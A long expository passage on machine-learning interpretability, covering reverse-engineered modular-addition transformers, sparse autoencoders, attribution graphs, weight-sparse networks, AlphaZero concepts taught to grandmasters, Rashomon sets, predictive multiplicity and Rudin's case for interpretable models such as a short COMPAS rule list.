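One of those tiny networks adds two whole numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130, so the right answer is 17. The network is a classifier with 113 categories, one for each possible remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers contain attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and ordinary layers of hidden units. This one has one of each, with 512 hidden units.

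The network quickly memorised its training pairs but got most other pairs wrong. It became almost perfect on those other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

By then the network was treating numbers as angles, as people do when they read a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 300° plus 90° is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. The network used five circles at once. Each step from one number to the next was 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others.

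On the circle with steps of 14/113, the number 60 ends up at 156.1° after seven full turns, and 70 ends up at 242.1°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here that gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network has now added the two angles. It compares their sum with the angle for each possible answer by taking the cosine of the difference. The angle for 17 is also 38.2°, so the difference is 0 and the cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

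One circle isn't enough, because the angle for 25 is only about 3° away from the angle for 17. The other circles separate them.

| Size of one step | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14/113 of a turn | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35/113 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41/113 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42/113 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52/113 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total, if all five count equally | 5.00 | 1.40 |

This is an unusual way to add two numbers, so the researchers needed good evidence that the network uses it. They found that a weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely follow a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. When they replaced those units with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five circles from the outputs raised the loss a lot,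 while removing everything except the five circles cut the loss by 70%.

That last result is the most convincing. The formulas don't fit about 5% of the variation and 79 hidden units well, so the claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the network is slightly overstated. But the parts the explanation leaves out seem to hurt the network's performance more than they help it.

The work took a lot of manual effort, and it helped that mathematicians already knew what to look for. Networks that *multiply* modulo a prime seemed much messier, with every frequency present at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the method of analysis. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents when each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis puts the numbers in the order of these powers, only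 a few frequencies remain and the algorithm is readable again. The wrong coordinates had hidden the network's structure, and Boge had the same worry about SciNet, the pendulum network.

### The same task, a different algorithm

Deciphering one network may not explain others trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. Both arranged the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention added the angles, as the network that adds modulo 113 does, but the other used the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

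This also works on a clock face. The midpoints between 10 and 3, 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 4 and 9 all lie on the same line through the centre, and each pair adds up to 1 on the clock. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The lines divide the face into slices, so the researchers named the method "Pizza". The network doesn't have to multiply two inputs, which is hard without attention.

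The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

The researchers tested which method the network was using by isolating single circles and comparing the outputs with each method's formula. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock method could have found the circles in the weights, seen that the clock formula fitted fairly well, and accepted the wrong explanation.

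Other networks in the study ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side, or did something more complicated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with such differences all implement a single abstract algorithm. That would simplify the task of interpreting them, but a developer would still have to check how a particular network carries out the algorithm.

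### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers studying a network trained on text or photographs have no known set of functions, such as sines and cosines, to look for. The network's units also tend to mix unrelated features because of superposition. To separate these features, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder.

Its input is a list of activations a from one layer of the original network. An encoder multiplies them by weights, adds biases and replaces negative results with 0, which gives a longer list z of candidate features. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each feature has an arrow, as the topics did in the earlier example with money, music and cooking, and the decoder adds up the arrows in proportion to the features' values. If â is the rebuilt version, training minimises a loss such as

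‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the error in reconstructing the activations, and the second is a penalty on active features, with λ setting its strength. Neither part uses labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the first part prevents the encoder from producing tidy features that don't preserve the original activations.

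In the three-topic example, an email about money has the activations (1, 0). The decoder can rebuild these exactly from a value of 1 for money, or from 2 for money, 1 for music and 1 for cooking, because the music and cooking arrows together cancel one unit of money. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, simpler one.

The result is a long list of unnamed features. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and choose a label, such as "text about cooking". Many features are easy to label, which is why the method became popular.

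But a feature that is easy to label may still be the wrong one. If two features always occur together in the data, no method of this kind can tell them apart without further assumptions. If every email about money were also about music, and vice versa, one arrow pointing between the two would rebuild the activations just as well as two arrows, with a smaller sparsity penalty. Autoencoders also rebuild activations imperfectly, and whatever is in the remaining error has no label.

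Autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. The older type of autoencoder learned more consistent features across runs than the type that had become standard. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that good scores on the usual tests don't guarantee that another training run would find the same features.

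Because of this, finding a feature for, say, a patient's race in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the network treats race as a separate quantity. The features may still be real, since two different descriptions of the same activations can both be accurate.

Comparisons with probes have also been disappointing. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one concept. To find the arrow for money, they would label some emails as about money or not, then train something like a perceptron on the activations. If an autoencoder had recovered the network's real features, a detector built from them should do about as well as a probe. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which uses a related method, lists poor classification results among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)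 cites a March 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the research a lower priority.

Labels give a probe an advantage, but they limit it to concepts that somebody has thought to name. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Sparse autoencoders may still be a good way to discover which concepts are worth probing for.

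### Tracing a language model's steps

A list of features doesn't show how they work together to produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, developed a method for tracing these interactions in language models, which are also classifiers in that they choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's hidden units that approximates their outputs using features that are mostly inactive. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, the replacement has up to 30 million features. For a given prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and draws the result as a graph. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the program removes the least important parts. People then group the remaining features and name the groups. The researchers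 test the resulting explanation by changing features inside the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to study how a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. This was evidence that the model did more than recall a memorised answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

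They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

These impressive results come from the prompts where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the model is understood. The researchers also chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying.

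The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, on prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections. For a disguised request to write a password-stealing program, the corrections made up almost the whole graph at the words of the request, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

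Attention is another difficulty, because the method takes as given where the model moves information and doesn't explain why. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because features marked B as the correct option, but not the more important step of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

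The features may also be narrower than the researchers want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve.

Addition shows how easily people can mislabel a feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers along several paths at once. Some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others work like entries in a table, such as one that gives a final 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The researchers checked these features on every possible sum and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples alone. They had labelled one feature "the answer ends in 5", but it responded only to numbers ending in 6 and 9. Few features of ordinary language can be checked so thoroughly, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

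Anthropic estimates the human effort at a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Researchers must also train the replacement, but only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a unit can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

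The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a program looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it while every other unit was held at its average value. These parts, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the full network severely damaged performance on the task, so the network was using it.

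One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the network produces.

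Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. Anyone who understands this can predict that in a very long list, the network will close an inner list with one bracket when it needs two, because the average gets diluted. The researchers tested this, and the network made the mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

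That is among the strongest kinds of evidence for an explanation, because the researchers learned about an error before they had seen it and then confirmed it.

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day of one researcher's time on each. They are confident in their explanation of the quotation mark circuit and reasonably confident in their explanation of the bracket circuit, but they only partly understood the third, which tracks a variable's type. Even the units in the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so explaining how it does its task doesn't fully explain what its units do.

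The readable networks need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They are also hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To get partly around these limits, the researchers trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between their activations. In preliminary results, when they changed the sparse network's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark.

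*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can also test whether people can learn something that a network has learned, even if nobody can write it down. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses both to look ahead.

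The team looked for directions in the hidden layers of AlphaZero's network that corresponded to plans in its play. They kept only the directions that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples and use. They then picked positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, then solved a set of puzzles without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

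| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one by only a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, as the team acknowledges that difficulty varied, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The results are encouraging, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts.

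In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can immediately chase it away. The bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached in one move. The point is to lure the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's position. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn has moved. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the final square, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing it. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of four afterwards.

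For another concept, gaining space while a pawn behind, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle at the first stage but rejected it in a later one. Players also often mentioned the right move in their comments but chose another, perhaps because the right move went against their habits.

The chess master who found Quinlan's 177-node tree incomprehensible had tried to read the rule itself, whereas the grandmasters learned from examples, as chess players usually do, and never saw the network's weights. They may have learned part of the chess knowledge encoded in AlphaZero's weights without anyone being able to state it. The team found links between the first concept and familiar ones such as space and recapturing pieces, but those links fall far short of a definition that an auditor could check.

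### The position in December 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, still describes a gap between what networks can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as networks grow. It also says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that ordinary testing misses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), from July, is somewhat more positive. It presents the successes as proof that networks contain structure that people can at least sometimes recover, but adds that most of the detailed work covers small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

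Image classifiers were among the first deep networks that researchers tried to interpret. As Barez and colleagues recount, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2014 that AlexNet, an image classifier, builds up from edges to more complex patterns. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms, and much later work applied that idea to language models. Researchers have found convincing circuits in image networks too, though superposition is also a problem there.

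How much of a network needs to be deciphered depends on what a developer wants to know. A developer may be able to find out whether an image classifier relies on a copyright tag by tracing one path through the network or editing a few photographs. Ruling out every shortcut of that kind would require an account nearly as complete as the one Nanda and colleagues gave of a network that does modular addition, and researchers can't yet produce one for a network large enough to sort photographs or X-rays.

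## Equally accurate rules, and whether a simple one is among them

A developer who can't decipher a network may be able to replace it with a readable rule. Many rules usually fit the same training data about equally well, and one of them may be short enough for a person to follow.

The three-email spam filter is a small example. When its learner started with every weight at zero, it reached weights of (2, −1, −1) for "click", "dollar" and "meeting", with a bias of 0. If it starts at (0, 2, 0) instead, with "dollar" already counted as a sign of spam, it makes six corrections, subtracting email B three times and adding email C three times. It then stops at (3, −1, 0), again with a bias of 0.

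Both filters classify the three training emails correctly. The original filter gives an email with all three words a total of 0 and lets it through, while the new one gives it 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 and blocks it. The two filters give the same results for the other seven possible emails. The new filter also gives the same results as the decision tree that blocks any email containing "click", although this isn't obvious from the filter's weights.

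There are 32 ways to label the five emails that weren't in the training set. With suitable weights and bias, a perceptron can produce 13 of them and still get the three training emails right. Eight of these rules block the email with all three words, and five let it through. Each of the other four unseen emails, including the one with none of the words, is also blocked by some of the rules and let through by others.

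### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the set of all models of the kind the developer is considering, L is the average loss on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a tolerance. If the best spam filter in F gets 5% of the training emails wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every filter in F that gets at most 6% wrong.

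With the 0-1 loss and a tolerance of 0, the Rashomon set of perceptrons for the three emails contains infinitely many combinations of weights, since doubling all the weights and the bias changes no answers. But these combinations produce only 13 different sets of answers. Semenova and colleagues keep the two counts separate because having many models doesn't necessarily mean having many different decisions.

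### How often accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when about equally accurate models give different answers for the same case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures it in two ways, both of which compare a baseline model with the others in its Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one of the other models gives a different answer from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one of the other models.

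One of their examples has the same structure as the exactly-one-word rule. Suppose there are 100 emails, 25 with neither "dollar" nor "meeting", 25 with only "dollar", 25 with only "meeting" and 25 with both, and an email is spam if it contains exactly one of the words. A perceptron can classify at most 75 of them correctly, and there are four ways to do so, each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of these classifiers disagree about 50 emails, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because no email gets the same answer from all four.

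When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. They therefore can't disagree more often than their error rates added together, which gives the limit

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error) + θ

In the example, the maximum disagreement is 2 × 25% = 50%, and the two rules reach it. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases.

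Classifiers that predict crime can be nearly equally accurate and still disagree about many people. Marx and colleagues used data on 5,380 defendants to predict whether police would arrest them again. The best linear classifier got 32.7% of the training cases wrong. Among linear classifiers at most one percentage point worse, they found one that changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of the defendants would have received a different prediction from at least one of these classifiers. Across eight such datasets, this last share ranged from 4% to 53%.

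These are worst-case figures, because for each defendant a program searched for an accurate model that would disagree with the baseline. When the researchers instead compared 1,100 models from a standard statistics package, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A developer who trains a few alternatives may therefore see little disagreement and wrongly conclude that all accurate models make nearly the same predictions.

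The disagreement may affect some groups more than others. In a dataset on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studies models that give a probability instead of a yes or no, reports 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people when the models predict the risk of rearrest. The most affected group seems to depend on the data and the measure.

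Ordinary training is enough to produce deep networks that disagree with one another. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on medical images such as X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, a statistical test distinguished only two of 1,000 networks from the best in their group.

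Depending on the dataset and design, networks in the same group gave different diagnoses for between 1.2% and 50% of the images. An image counted even if only one network out of 50 differed from the rest, so the upper figure doesn't mean that the networks were evenly split on half the images. The statistical test also doesn't prove that the networks were equally good. It found no significant difference between the networks in one ultrasound group, although their accuracy varied by up to 16%.

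Models usually agreed more often when they were more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, a larger version of one network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images with a unanimous diagnosis rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate, and about 5% of the images switched between unanimous and disputed diagnoses, so using it mostly changed which patients' diagnoses depended on chance.

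A patient or loan applicant could reasonably object to this. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the phrase "crisis of justifiability", from Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, to describe cases where one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would grant. It reviews evidence that models disagree most near the boundary between categories, as well as ways to adjust them so they disagree less. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring this disagreement to assess how reliable a system is for a particular person, which can't be judged from overall accuracy.

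One use for such a measure is to flag disputed cases for a human expert. This won't catch every error, since Lockfisch and colleagues also found images that all 50 networks got wrong in the same way.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a finite dataset often allows a large and varied set of accurate models, and that such a set probably contains at least one that people can understand. If so, a court or hospital can't defend using an opaque model by saying that accuracy required it.

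Rudin points out that very different learners, such as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, frequently perform about equally well on the same data, which she takes as evidence that these sets are often large. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past convictions. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but allows that one could exist.

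Rudin argues that adding an explanation to an opaque model is not good enough. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which ones. If the explanation matched perfectly, nobody would need the original model, because the explanation would be a readable replacement for it.

She also argues that readable models can become more accurate, because people notice problems in the data and fix them. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results and reprocessing the data made a much bigger difference, and the final models that were most accurate were simple ones.

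Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it would be useful even if her argument about Rashomon sets were wrong for many problems.

### How much the theory proves

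Semenova and colleagues try to turn "probably contains a simple model" into mathematics. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models in F that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose the simple models were a random sample from F. If the ratio is r, the chance that k simple models include at least one accurate one is about

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With a ratio of 1% and 500 simple models, that is 99.3%.

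Real ratios are much smaller. Semenova and colleagues treat a ratio of about 10⁻³⁷ percent as large in their experiments with decision trees seven levels deep. At that ratio, a random sample would need around 10³⁹ simple models to have a good chance of including an accurate one. They describe the random sample as an artificial example, and luck clearly isn't enough to explain why simple models work.

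Their main theorem guarantees that the Rashomon set contains simple models if two conditions hold. The loss must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its loss, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. For example, suppose all outputs are between 0 and 1 and a simple model's outputs are always within 0.01 of the best complex model's. Its squared loss is then at most 0.02 higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is 0.02. The larger the Rashomon set, the more simple models the theorem guarantees.

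The second condition, that a simple model lies close to every accurate complex one, is almost enough by itself to establish the theorem's conclusion that an accurate simple model exists. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check for real data and learning algorithms.

The experiments by Semenova and colleagues are more persuasive. They ran five learners on 38 public datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. The learners ranged from logistic regression and single decision trees to random forests and boosted trees. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, all five learners, including the simple ones, were within about five percentage points of one another in accuracy. This suggests an easy test for developers, who can train several standard models and look for a readable one if they all do about equally well. However, a gap of five points might matter a great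 deal to a hospital. Semenova and colleagues also warn that the trees they used to estimate the ratio may be unsuitable for images.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that simple models should often do well when the data are noisy. Two defendants may have the same age and record, yet police arrest only one of them again. No rule that uses only age and record can get both right, and a complicated rule built to separate such people will mostly fit chance patterns in the training data. Developers who suspect such noise can therefore expect good results from simpler models, even if they don't know how much there is. In 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was larger for simpler kinds of model.

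### A short rule list against COMPAS

The best-known test of Rudin's argument concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret formula to score defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, used data from Broward County, Florida, to learn a list of rules that predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years.

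1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Over ten rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data, rule lists like this were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by nearly two percentage points from round to round, so the difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. The rule list uses three facts about a person, while COMPAS uses more than 130.

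Quinlan's tree learner picks one question at a time and never reconsiders, which can leave it with far more questions than it needs. The learner behind this rule list, called CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one error per hundred cases to be worth including. CORELS builds lists rule by rule and abandons an unfinished list once it can prove that no completion would beat the best list so far. It usually finds the best list within seconds, and within about ten minutes it can prove that no other list made from the same candidate rules would score better on the training data.

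Other researchers got similar results with different methods. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear model with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. The features were age and total number of previous convictions, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS was 65% accurate and a logistic regression model was 68% accurate, while human participants who were told after each guess whether they were right reached 64%.

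This is strong evidence that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complicated learned rules, because COMPAS isn't one. Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would apparently be interpretable if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists were also as accurate as random forests, which are the more relevant comparison.

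Even so, a rule that needs more inputs creates more chances for data-entry errors. Rudin points out that people type the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire into a computer. If they make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

The rule list also has arbitrary features. It predicts an arrest for a man of 20 with no record, but not for the same man at 21. At 24, a third prior offence doesn't change the prediction, but a fourth does. Other rules of similar accuracy would draw these lines elsewhere, and the linear classifiers that Marx and colleagues compared on COMPAS data were fairly simple too. The line is just as arbitrary when the rule is readable, but a defendant can much more easily see where it is and argue about it.

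### What transparency costs on tabular data

Recidivism is hard to predict, which may partly explain the similar scores, but credit scoring has produced similar results. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how Hoadley, a researcher at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, tried many ways of making readable models more complex and saw no improvement. In 2018 the same company, by then called FICO, ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and that one won a special prize.

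A broader comparison covered nearly 100 standard datasets, on topics such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school INSEAD's publication, reports that in almost 70% of them a more explainable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. This supports Rudin's position, but in roughly 30% of the datasets the transparent models were less accurate. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes the same research, so the figures date from 2023 or earlier and can't establish how transparent models compare with the best opaque ones of 2026.

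The accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models can depend on how people measure accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of model on two public datasets, to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. In both cases the best opaque model was right 89% of the time and the best interpretable one 88%.

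But schools and tax offices have limited staff, so the researchers also measured how often the models were right about the top 25% of their lists. For students, the best models of both kinds scored 77%. For houses, the best opaque model scored 85% and the best interpretable one 78%, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show. If assessors inspected a quarter of the 21,613 houses in the data, the opaque model would be right about roughly 380 more of them.

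On the other side, Sushant Agarwal, of the University of Waterloo, proves within a formal framework that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This doesn't contradict Semenova and colleagues, who allow the simple model to be slightly worse. Only a comparison on the actual data can show how much worse it is in practice.

### Whether users understand simple models better

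Bell and colleagues also tested the other half of the supposed trade-off, whether people understand interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and another 168 in real estate. Each participant used one opaque model and one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear model). They guessed what each model would predict about a student or house and picked the feature they thought was most important to its predictions overall.

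The researchers found no significant difference between opaque and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the question at the top was the most important, which isn't always true. As with the apartment-price models, the extra detail seems to have hindered participants.

This result casts doubt on the assumption that publishing a simple model will help the people who use it. But all participants saw a summary of which features mattered most, so even those with the opaque model had some help understanding it. Some participants also misunderstood the question about the most important feature and chose the one that mattered most for the particular student or house.

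Bell and colleagues tested whether users could predict what a model would do after a few minutes with it. Rudin's case depends more on whether a specialist with plenty of time can find a mistake. The doctors' asthma rule is a mistake that someone could find and fix in a readable model, and this experiment included nothing like it.

### Images, sound and language

Rudin's argument is weakest where the features have no obvious meaning. Even a short rule list about pixels would be useless to a reader, because hardly anyone could interpret "if pixel 5,012 is brighter than 0.6". The same is true of a sound recording, which a computer stores as thousands of measurements of air pressure per second. Photographs also tend to have less noisy labels than court records, since people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a fire engine. A complicated rule can therefore gain more from fine detail.

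Rudin accepts that deep networks greatly improved accuracy on images. She proposes building networks whose last steps people can follow. She describes one by Chen, Li and colleagues that classifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. To recognise a clay-coloured sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with typical examples, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

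The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are more faithful to it than a heatmap added afterwards. However, hidden layers still compute the similarities, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting.

Words, unlike pixels, have meanings, but a model that only adds up word weights ignores word order, as Burrell's spam filter did. Models that handle whole sentences well need internal features, and making those features readable takes a lot of compute, as OpenAI found with its weight-sparse networks. A Rashomon set of language models might still contain a readable model as capable as the others, but nobody has found one, and existing theorems don't guarantee that one exists.

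## Whether some learned rules are beyond human comprehension

Some philosophers and computer scientists suspect that people could never fully understand certain learned rules. They may mean that no person could check all the steps, that no computer could find an explanation in a reasonable time, that every short explanation would be wrong somewhere, or that people lack a concept the rule depends on. A rule can have any one of these problems without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

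### Too many steps to check

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about the opacity of networks' internal features, first raised the issue for computer simulations. Doboszewski and Elder recount his 2004 observation that people can't directly inspect most of the steps between a simulation's start and its result. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes his 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for knowing whether and why the result is right. Ratti quotes Humphreys's definition of a stronger kind, essential epistemic opacity, in which the person's nature makes it impossible to know all these elements.

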